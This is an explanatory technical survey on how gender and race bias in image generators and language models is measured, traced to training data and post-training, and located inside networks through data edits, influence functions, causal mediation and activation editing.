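|---|---|---|
| Random sample that mentions the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without stated gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt, without stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears without any change to the model. Using the training captions themselves as prompts removed the mismatch entirely and reduced the average amplification for version 1.4 to 0.68 points. This figure understates the amplification because many of the captions specified gender. For captions that didn't, the average was 2.05 points.

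### What the corrections leave unexplained

The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt. With both corrections, version 1.4 amplified the imbalance by 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" and by 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". In the same model's images, women were 9.4% of attorneys in portraits and 65.1% when the prompt described them "at work".

The average also leaves out occupations whose majority changed from one gender to the other. Supervisors were 65.2% women in the training pictures but between 4.8% and 18.3% in the pictures from version 1.4. Surgeons changed from mostly men to mostly women with three of the four prompts, from 30.2% women to as much as 82.5%. These differences are among the largest in the study, and the explanation about captions was never tested on them. A low average therefore doesn't mean that the model matches its training data for every occupation.

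In the paper's opening example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model draws. But they also make up 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions don't state gender, so by this corrected comparison the model seems to amplify nothing. In the full results, only one of the eight combinations of version and prompt came close to the example, with 10.6% women. The other seven produced between 0% and 2.6%, which would still be amplification by the corrected comparison. A later survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), still illustrates amplification by comparing the 25% with the 10%, which Seshadri and colleagues warned against.

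*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) instead compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with the US workforce and finds that they underrepresent women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points. These gaps are consistent with the smaller ones above because they include the combined effect of the training data and the model. For example, women make up 48% of US scientists, 33.4% of the scientists in Seshadri and colleagues' training sample, and 1% to 18% of those in the newer study's generated pictures, so roughly 15 points of the shortfall were already in the training data.

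### Who gets written about

A model can also copy its corpus accurately and still learn something false about the world. About half the people born in 1801 were women, but a Wikipedia page about somebody born that year is much more likely to be about a man. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, calls the resulting error selection collider bias. The graph has these arrows:

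- date or place → access to resources ← gender
- access to resources → inclusion in the corpus
- date or place → the text about a person
- gender → the pronouns in that text

"Resources" here means whatever a person needs to become well known enough to be written about. Date and gender both affect access to resources, so access is a collider. Access in turn affects who is included in a corpus, and selecting on an effect of a collider creates the same kind of correlation as selecting on the collider itself. Date and gender therefore become correlated in the text, even though they are independent in the population.

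Suppose an early and a late period each have 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Writers record 10% of the men in both periods, but 2% of the women in the early period and 8% in the late one.

| Period | Women in the population | Men recorded | Women recorded | Women among those recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 100 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Late | 50% | 100 | 80 | 44.4% |

A model trained on these records could correctly learn that 16.7% of early biographies are about women, but it would make an error if it applied that figure to everyone alive at the time.

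Gender correlates with date because the ratio between the rates at which writers recorded men and women changes. If writers had recorded 20% of men and 4% of women in the late period, women would be 16.7% of the records in both periods. The corpus would still underrepresent women, but gender would not correlate with date.

Somebody who knew the recording rates could correct the proportions by counting each early woman five times and each late woman 1.25 times. But the rates aren't in the corpus, so they would have to come from a source such as a census. Reweighting also can't recover the lives that nobody recorded. If the 20 early women were all aristocrats, counting each of them five times would give the model 100 aristocrats.

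### Testing models with dates and places

McMilin's *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) tested whether language models had learned such correlations by giving them sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". The sentences convey only that a person existed, so the date should not affect the pronoun. In two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, the probability of a female pronoun rose with the date (correlations of 0.83 and 0.76). It also rose across countries ordered from least to most equal by the World Economic Forum's gender gap index (0.48 and 0.72).

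The probability of a male pronoun changed much less with the date (correlations of −0.12 and −0.29), partly because both models used more gendered pronouns for years after 2000. This fits the selection account less well, since a growing share of women among the people recorded should make "he" less likely as "she" becomes more likely.

McMilin's later study, *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2024), extended the test to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo. Model size had little influence on the correlations, even across a thousandfold range, while post-training seemed to matter more. The date mattered mainly when the sentence left the gender open. In the larger version of RoBERTa, changing the year moved the probability of a female pronoun by 9 to 20 points in six ambiguous sentences about a doctor and a patient. The change was half a point or less in the two sentences where the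 pronoun clearly referred to "the man" or "the woman".

These tests show that the date in the prompt affects the pronoun, but they do not show that selection into the corpus is the reason. Writers in 1850 also used "he" for people of unknown sex, which could teach a model to link early dates with "he" even if the corpus covered men and women equally.

McMilin checked one prediction of the selection account. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that people had shared on the discussion site Reddit, while BERT's did not. If unequal participation in Reddit's forums was the cause, forum names should affect pronouns more in RoBERTa. They did, with a correlation for female pronouns of 0.34 in RoBERTa and 0.05 in BERT. But RoBERTa also trained on more text of other kinds, and some forum names are not neutral, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

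Training the same network on different corpora gives a cleaner comparison. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT networks of four sizes on Wikipedia, on a web crawl called CC-100, or on both. As the networks grew, the difference between "he" and "she" across 28 occupations widened slightly with Wikipedia and narrowed with the web crawl. They trained only one network for each combination of size and corpus, so some of this could be chance, but the choice of corpus probably affected the bias.

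The result doesn't establish which property of the corpus mattered. Ali and colleagues found that "professor" and "teacher" appeared with male pronouns more often in Wikipedia, and suggest that such counts might explain the result. But only four of the ten occupations they list differed significantly between the corpora, and the corpora also differ in topic and tone.

### From a corpus to a tuned model

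In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) trace occupational gender bias from pretraining data to a model's final version, using the open model OLMo 7B and its three-trillion-token pretraining corpus, Dolma. They searched the whole corpus for 220 occupations, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the occupation.

They then collected over three million texts from three versions of the model: the base model, one tuned on instructions, and one tuned on both instructions and preferences. They counted a text as female if it contained female words and no male ones, counted it as male in the reverse case, and discarded the rest. Their main measure is the percentage of women in the model's texts minus the percentage in the corpus, averaged over occupations. Unlike Seshadri and colleagues' measure, it keeps the direction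 of the change. The table also gives the average distance from an equal split, in percentage points.

| Source | Women's share compared with the corpus | Distance from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | | 25 |
| Base model | −8.52 | 35 |
| Tuned on instructions | +10.53 | 21 |
| Tuned on instructions and preferences | +27.12 | 25 |

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the corpus. The base model's percentages of women correlated strongly with the corpus percentages but were even lower, while the tuned models' percentages correlated less. The last version is as far from an equal split as the corpus, but only because many occupations rose above 50% women.

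Thaler and colleagues suggest that a more balanced set of tuning examples explains the increase in women, but the counts for individual occupations don't fit this explanation well. By their count, the set was 61% male and 39% female, closer to equal than Dolma. Within it, installation and repair jobs leaned slightly female (52%), while computing and mathematics had the strongest male lean (72%). If the model had simply reproduced these counts, women should have gained most in repair jobs, but compared with the base model they gained about 11 points there and 24 in computing and mathematics. Gadhia and colleagues also had trouble using counts in OLMo 3's tuning data to explain why it produced more women.

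The model versions were also given different kinds of prompts. The base model completed openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", because it can't reliably follow instructions, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber." Some of the difference between −8.52 and +10.53 could therefore come from the prompts. The researchers didn't match the corpus sentences to either kind of prompt, so the base model's apparent amplification may shrink with matching, as Stable Diffusion's did. Counting words in a sentence also doesn't show whom they describe. For example, "She thanked the surgeon" links a female word to a surgeon of unknown gender.

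The study measures what the corpus contains and what each version generates, but it does not change the corpus. The link it finds between the two is therefore observational, no matter how many documents it counts.

### A checklist of rival explanations

A shared cause is easy to overlook when a model has several parts. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a component of CLIP, a separate model whose training data isn't public. If CLIP's data and LAION reflect the same habits of people who post pictures online, counts in LAION could predict a bias that came from CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate CLIP's influence from LAION's. They also used CLIP to label gender in both the training and the generated pictures, so a consistent labeling error could make the two sets look more alike than they are.

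A model can also learn associations indirectly, by combining information from different documents. A corpus might never mention the gender of a phlebotomist, the person who draws blood for tests, but often mention phlebotomists with nurses and nurses with "she". A model could then portray phlebotomists as women, even though a direct count of gendered words used with "phlebotomist" would find none. Girrbach and colleagues name such indirect links as one possible source of the bias their counts don't predict.

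An auditor can use the following checks before paying for an experiment that edits the data and retrains the model.

| Rival explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts differ from the training text | Captions specify a "female mechanic", but prompts only a "mechanic" | Compare with training text that resembles the prompts, and use some of that text as prompts |
| Selection into the corpus | Writers recorded 10% of men but 2% of women | Compare the corpus with a census, and compare models whose corpora include people by different rules |
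| Common causes | CLIP and LAION both draw on pictures from the web | List the data behind every component, and have people check the labels on both sides |
| Associations from other documents | "Phlebotomist" appears with "nurse", and "nurse" with "she" | Count links through shared words, and test occupations that have no direct link to gender |

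## Testing a training-data cause by editing the data and retraining

To find out whether certain documents cause a bias, a researcher can edit them, train the model again and see whether the bias changes. Corpus counts can match a model's output because of some shared cause, but a controlled edit rules that explanation out. Training a large model from the start for every question would cost too much, so researchers usually repeat only a short stretch of training. Nadkarni and colleagues turned this into a general recipe, which for a bias works like this:

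1. Choose test items on which the model shows the bias at a particular checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training).
2. Search the documents that the model read just before that checkpoint for ones that might have caused the bias.
3. Edit those documents, and keep all the others in their original order.
4. Return to the previous checkpoint and train on the edited batch. Restore the optimizer's state too, meaning the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight.
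5. Repeat the same stretch several times with the edited documents and several times with the originals, then compare the two sets of runs.

Edited runs should be compared with reruns on the unedited data rather than with the original checkpoint. In a related experiment on exam questions, Nadkarni and colleagues picked questions that the model answered correctly at a given checkpoint, so that checkpoint scored 100%. When they repeated the training on identical documents, the new copies scored only 78% to 90%. Without those reruns, a researcher would have attributed this drop of 10 to 22 points to the edit. Likewise, when test items are chosen because the original model was biased on them, retraining alone will tend to lower the measured bias.

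### The Pythia pronoun swap

An earlier experiment of this kind used Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same public data in the same order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in that part of the data. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried this over the last 21%.

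The researchers tested the models on sentences from WinoBias, each mentioning two occupations and a pronoun. The model had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace one of the occupations. Stereotyped answers became less common at every model size, and the largest model switched from favoring the stereotypes to favoring their opposites. On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences about gender also fell at every size. A general test of language ability showed little damage.

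However, the edit also changed text that wasn't about occupations, so the models may partly have learned to say "her" more often. If half the stereotyped answers are "her", a model that always answers "her" will score 50%, which this test counts as no bias. That can't easily explain the largest model's result, which went past 50%. Biderman and colleagues also didn't repeat their training with different random seeds, because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

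### A narrower swap in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues edited only documents that mention particular professions. They tested OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 783 sentence pairs from WinoBias. In one pair, the first sentence has a developer arguing with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the second replaces "she" with "he". The models had to identify which profession the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as a model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't. US labor statistics determine which professions count as male or female.

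The researchers selected pairs in which the model got only the stereotyped version right. They then found the documents that mention the professions in those pairs and changed every stereotyped pronoun in them, replacing "he" with "she" for mostly male professions and, in a separate experiment, "she" with "he" for mostly female ones. They ran each condition three times.

| Model | New pronouns | Steps repeated | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
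|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Female | 5,500 to 6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B | Male | 5,500 to 6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Female | 2,000 to 2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Male | 2,000 to 2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap shrank in all four experiments, even though the edits changed fewer than 1% of tokens. The smaller model had the larger gap and the larger reduction. The results for the 7B model are less precise, because with only 18 pairs a single changed answer moves the gap by 5.6 points.

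This version of the test avoids the main problem with the Pythia experiment. The sentence already contains the pronoun and the model only picks a profession, so a general habit of saying "she" wouldn't help. But the search for documents counted any page that mentioned a mechanic and a "he" anywhere, even if "he" was the customer, so the experiment can't show whether pronouns that refer to the worker matter more than other pronouns.

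A swap also adds evidence against the stereotype as well as removing evidence for it, so the reduction in bias may overstate how much the original documents caused. For example, if 80 documents about mechanics use "he" and 20 use "she", changing "he" to "they" only removes the 80 uses of "he", while changing "he" to "she" also raises the number of documents with "she" from 20 to 100.

It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. According to Yahia and colleagues, the 1B model's pretraining takes about 1.9 million steps, and its stereotyped preferences rise most sharply in the first 130,000. The edited stretch falls within that early period but covers only about 0.03% of pretraining. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the bias at the end of that stretch, and training on later documents could have restored it.

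### What a partial reduction shows

The swap reduced the bias without removing it. Suppose the gap averages 60 points in the unedited reruns and 40 in the edited ones. The 20-point drop is enough to show that pronouns in that batch are a cause. The remaining 40 points could come from pronouns in earlier batches, from words such as "waitress", or from links the model learned by combining information across documents. Because the experiment didn't edit the earlier batches, pronouns could cause more than a third of the bias.

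Researchers can look for the missing causes by widening the edit. In an experiment on facts such as the capital of France, Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced documents that mention both the country and the city. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentions either one, the models didn't learn the facts at all. But the wider edit replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the narrower one, which makes it harder to tell which property of the documents mattered. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the edits hadn't simply damaged the models.

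Documents may contribute to a bias even if editing them has no effect. For example, if a model can learn that mechanics are men from either news reports or novels, removing only the news reports may change nothing.

### Why identical runs differ

Rounding probably explains why spreading the training over many processors makes identical reruns differ. A computer that keeps only three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from left to right, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Processors that share a calculation don't always combine their results in the same order, and the differences can grow over billions of additions.

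Three runs per condition are enough to detect only a fairly large effect. If the bias score has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be noise.

Models that start from different random weights can vary much more. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. They gave each copy a small program that matched pronouns to people. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the program's preference for one gender and the real share of women in the job. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies.

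### The swap as a repair

Counterfactual data augmentation uses the same kind of edit to reduce a bias rather than test its cause. In the simplest version, a program adds a copy of each sentence with the gender swapped. The 80 documents with "he" and 20 with "she" become 100 of each, so the occupation no longer predicts the pronoun. Swapping gender in only one direction is a stronger test of the cause, but it is a worse way to reduce bias because it can leave a model with the opposite stereotype, as it did with the largest Pythia model.

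Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which a program had randomly swapped pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, while accuracy hardly changed. The retrained models' correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range, so a researcher who compared one original model at 0.1 with an unrelated retrained one at 0.4 would conclude that retraining had made the bias worse. Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids this error and shows a reduction that was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The original models didn't get 50,000 extra steps on unedited text, though, so a little of the improvement might come from the additional training.

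They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the augmented text. The average correlation was lower still, at 0.192, but the difference from the method that used less compute wasn't significant (p = 0.13) when they accounted for chance variation in both the seeds and the choice of occupations. Accounting only for the seeds gave p = 0.005, which would have made training from scratch look clearly better.

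The same caution applies to experiments that change the whole mixture of training data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Removing any of the sources they tried raised the CrowS-Pairs score for stereotypes about physical appearance, but every comparison used the same model trained on the full corpus. If that model happened to have a low score, every removal would seem to raise it. This is quite possible, because these are the scores that differed by up to 19 points between seeds.

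### Influence functions

Retraining tests one hypothesis at a time, and a corpus can contain billions of documents. An influence function estimates how much the model's behavior would change if a developer removed a given document, without any retraining. It multiplies three quantities:

influence = −(slope of the behavior) × (1 / curvature) × (slope of the document's loss)

The loss is the model's error in predicting the document, and its slope gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The curvature measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The slope of the behavior, here a bias score, is how much the score changes as the weights change. With many weights, the slopes are lists of numbers and the curvature is a large matrix. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in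 training should increase the bias.

A model whose only parameter is a predicted salary, trained by least squares on ten salaries that average $50,000, predicts $50,000. If one of those salaries is $90,000, removing it and retraining lowers the prediction by $4,444, to $45,556. The influence function estimates a fall of $4,000 because it calculates the effect of a tiny change in how much that salary counts in the training loss, then extrapolates linearly to full removal.

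The estimate is close here because the loss is bowl-shaped and training reached the bottom. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, and the curvature matrix of a large model is too big to use without approximations (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026). *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the estimates match retraining well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but poorly for neural networks. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found poor results on most tasks. They argue that part of the problem is how influence functions are defined, because a change in the weights doesn't always change what the model does.

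Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions at least identify the right kind of document. They trained small models with and without sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. High-influence documents were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. A document can get a high score because it shares some other feature with the test sentence. In a search for the causes of gender bias, a page about engines might score highly because the test sentence mentions a mechanic, even if the page contains nothing about gender.

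Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring training examples, including influence functions, similarity of meaning and simple word overlap. Different types of method agreed little on the overall ranking. Influence functions can also miss groups of documents that teach the same thing, because removing any one document has almost no effect (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026).

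*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measured each training example's influence on a general trait, such as sycophancy, instead of on one test sentence. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reliably weakened the trait. A simplified version of the method took 57 seconds per thousand examples instead of about 1,160. But half the examples in these training sets were deliberately bad, so they were probably easier to find than the sources of a social bias in ordinary text.

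### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence functions pick the wrong examples or whether deleting examples is a weak way to use them. They ranked the examples used to fine-tune four open models by influence on a target behavior, usually declining to answer questions with no known answer. They took 2.5% of the examples from each end of the ranking and, in separate runs, deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. Every run started from the same base model and kept the data in the same order.

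Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers had much stronger effects, and generally worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. The table shows a further experiment on refusing harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.792. "Encouraging" examples are those that should increase refusals according to their influence scores.

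| Change | Encouraging examples | Discouraging examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the encouraging examples should have lowered the score and deleting the discouraging ones should have raised it, but the score was 0.784 in both cases. Rewriting the encouraging examples to refuse raised the score far more than rewriting random ones. Rewriting the encouraging examples to comply lowered the score only slightly more than rewriting random ones, and rewriting the discouraging examples lowered it less. On some other tests, the encouraging examples had a clearly larger effect than random ones.

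A strong effect from rewriting examples shows that they are a good place to intervene when repairing a model. It doesn't show that the original examples caused the behavior, because the new answers teach something the old ones didn't. Luo and colleagues didn't aim any of their edits at social bias. The unmodified model scored 0.368 on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, and scores stayed between 0.328 and 0.371 under every change.

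### Testing post-training one stage at a time

To test whether post-training causes a bias, a researcher can measure the bias in the same model before and after each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favor the better of two answers, often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), and a final stage may reward answers that a program can check. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the model's size, design and pretraining stay the same. Gao and colleagues compared models from different years without holding these factors constant.

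The bias measure has to work at every stage of training. Yahia and colleagues considered BBQ, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer even after five worked examples, so they relied on the models' preferences between sentences. Post-training barely changed those preferences overall, though a few types of bias shifted slightly. The models continued to prefer the stereotypes whose words appear together most often in the pretraining corpus.

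*Aligning to What?* (2025) found something similar for dialect. It measured how strongly models associate African American English with different occupations before and after preference training. In almost every model, the association was weaker for more privileged occupations. Changing the base model, the preference data or the length of training made little difference. This pattern appeared when the African American English texts differed in meaning from the texts in the other dialect, so differences in content could account for some of it.

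Measuring bias repeatedly during a training stage gives more detail than a single before-and-after comparison. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked two kinds of social bias in a Llama model during DPO, testing the model every 100 steps and stopping when one kind had almost disappeared. A researcher who measured only that kind could have called the training a success without knowing what happened to the other.

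Post-training can have a large effect on other measures, as it did on the gender of characters in OLMo 3's stories. Based on Gadhia and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning, the first stage, accounts for almost three quarters of the total shift in the log-odds of a female character. The later stages may have had less left to change, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning is inherently more powerful. Applying preference training directly to the pretrained model would test this.

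A result from outside research on social bias suggests that a training stage's data can matter more than its method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a bias toward harmless options through two versions of OLMo. In the Instruct version, the bias hardly changed during fine-tuning and then jumped during DPO. In the Think version, which went through the same stages, it stayed near its original level. The Instruct version's DPO data compared chat answers, while the Think version's compared the quality of reasoning. This difference in data may explain the result, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two versions may differ in other ways too.

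A researcher can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method by editing the examples within a stage and repeating only that stage. For OLMo 3, this could mean swapping the genders in the fine-tuning examples, or removing those that contain stories, and then counting the female characters again. This might explain the increase in female characters, which word counts could not.

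## Finding which parts of the network carry the bias

To find out how a trained network gets from the word "nurse" to the word "she", researchers change its internal state while it processes a prompt. Retraining on edited documents can show that the documents cause a bias, but not how the network produces it.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and a block of neurons, each of which computes one number from a token's list. In "The nurse said that", attention heads have to bring information about the nurse to the word "that", where the model predicts the pronoun. The numbers that heads, neurons and layers produce for a prompt are their activations. Unlike the weights, activations change from prompt to prompt, so activation patching can copy them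 from one run into another.

### Transplanting one component's state

Causal mediation analysis can split an effect inside a network as it split the salary gap, with a piece of the network as the mediator instead of a job. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this use of the method. It takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt, "The nurse said that".
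2. Run the altered prompt, "The man said that". The change in the output is the total effect.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give one component the state it had in the altered run. The change from run 1 is the indirect effect through that component.
4. Run the altered prompt again, but give the component the state it had in the original run. The change from run 1 is the direct effect, which bypasses the component.

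Researchers can build mixtures like those in runs 3 and 4 inside a network and observe the outcomes, which they can only estimate when studying people.

Vig and colleagues measured the output as y, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". They measured each effect as a proportional change in y, such as y(man) / y(nurse) − 1. The first two rows of the table are from their example, and the last two are invented to show what transplanting one component might do.

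| Prompt | Component's state from | "he" | "she" | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | Nurse run | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 | |
| The man said that | Man run | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 | 92.6 (total) |
| The nurse said that | Man run | 14% | 10% | 1.4 | 9 (indirect) |
| The man said that | Nurse run | 29.5% | 2.5% | 11.8 | 83.3 (direct) |

This component carries about a tenth of the total effect (9/92.6). The direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total here, but they don't have to in a neural network.

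The total effect measures more than bias, because "he" is the right pronoun after "The man said that". A model with no stereotype about nurses, for which y(nurse) is 1, would still have a total effect of 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore mostly carry the ordinary meaning of "man" rather than a stereotype about nurses.

Another test in the study has less of this problem. The prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model chooses between "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The experimenter then changes "she" to "he". If the model had no gender stereotypes, this change should have little effect on its choice.

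### A few heads and many neurons

Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and an untrained copy with random weights. They used 2,873 prompts about professions, plus pronoun puzzles from the WinoBias and Winogender collections. The table shows the average total effects.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Professions | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
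| Distilled | 82 | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Small | 117 | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 345 | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Large | 774 | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Extra-large | 1,558 | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The untrained network shows almost no effect, so the effect comes from training. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The results on the pronoun puzzles mostly support this, but on the profession examples the smallest model had a larger effect than three of the four bigger ones. The averages for the puzzles leave out examples with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. With every WinoBias example included, the average effect for GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

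In GPT-2 small, transplanting 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on the WinoBias puzzles as transplanting all of them. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. For the professions, transplanting 4% of the neurons had as much effect as transplanting all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the first hidden layer or the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any processing. The embedding result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

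The neurons also produce most of their effect in combination. In GPT-2 small, transplanting them all at once had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of transplanting them one at a time added up to 4.0. An auditor who tested single neurons would therefore account for less than 4% of the effect. The attention heads act more independently, and the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every model.

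### What debiasing changes inside a model

*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) used the same analysis to compare GPT-2 small before and after debiasing. The debiasing methods were training on text with the genders swapped and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The neurons that changed most were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Those neurons also had the largest effects before debiasing, so a method that weakened every neuron by the same proportion would produce the same pattern.

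The total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout. It fell to 0.12 when the researchers trained the model to detect toxic comments without debiasing it. They suggest that this training may itself reduce bias. But Vig and colleagues also found an effect of 0.12 in an untrained network, so the model may have stopped using the noun to choose a pronoun. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful because the overall averages are lower than the averages for both male and female professions.

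Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. Training on swapped text lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9% to 55.0%, but raised the effect size from −0.02 to 0.86 on one test of how strongly the model associates gender with different fields.

### Pictures and words

Researchers can compare two separate paths in models that process both pictures and text. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, studied GLIP, which finds objects in pictures and doesn't generate anything. For each kind of object, they calculated how often GLIP wrongly reported it in pictures of men and in pictures of women, then added up the differences. The total was 1.434 on MSCOCO, a standard collection of pictures. The same calculation gave 0.278 for two random halves of the pictures of men and 0.359 for two random halves of the pictures of women, so chance explains some but not most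 of the 1.434.

Masking the people in the pictures reduced the total bias by 33%, while changing "man" and "woman" to "person" in the text reduced it by 15%. Changing only the attention heads in the part of GLIP that processes pictures produced about 53% of the reduction that masking did. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text does. But the comparison is uneven, because masking a person also removes clothing and posture, and GLIP's text input was only a list of object names, which contains little about gender.

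They then tried a repair on each path. For pictures, they averaged GLIP's internal features for the original picture with those for a version showing a face of the other gender. This reduced the bias by 22% and lowered GLIP's average precision from 46.6 to 46.2. A similar repair to the text reduced the bias by 8%.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Instead of transplanting a state from another prompt, researchers can ablate a component, which means setting its activations to zero or to their average. Other methods change only part of the activations, such as a direction or a sparse feature. A direction is a pattern across many activations that differs between, say, texts about men and texts about women. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable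 meaning, such as "legal language".

Each method can test whether a component is necessary for a bias (the bias shrinks without it) and whether it is sufficient (it produces the bias on its own).

| Method | Test of necessity | Test of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Keep the component's original state while the prompt changes | Give the component its altered state while the prompt stays the same |
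| Ablation | Ablate the component | Ablate everything else |
| Direction | Remove the direction from the activations | Add it to a prompt that has no cue to the group |
| Sparse features | Set the features to zero | Switch them on in a prompt that has no cue |

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same component. Suppose two attention heads both carry the nurse's gender to the end of the sentence, and the later layers need only one of them. Patching either head then changes the pronoun, but ablating either one has no effect because the other still carries the gender. An auditor who ablated heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating them in pairs would reveal the effect, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger models have far more.

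### Editing race and gender out of a hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used directions to repair a bias. They had models decide which applicants to interview, using prompts with realistic details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favor of Black and female applicants, even though the prompts warned against bias. These gaps favor the same groups as most of those Gao and colleagues found, but are much larger.

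The repair works on models with open weights and has three steps:

1. Collect activations from invented texts about members of each group, and average them. The difference between the two averages, scaled by how much each activation normally varies, gives the direction u.
2. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
3. As the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged: v_new = v + (b − v·u)u.

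For example, if the averages for White and Black applicants are 6 and 2, the edit sets every applicant's value to 4. Setting every value to zero would be simpler, but zero can be far from any value the network normally produces. When the researchers tried it, some models, including Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

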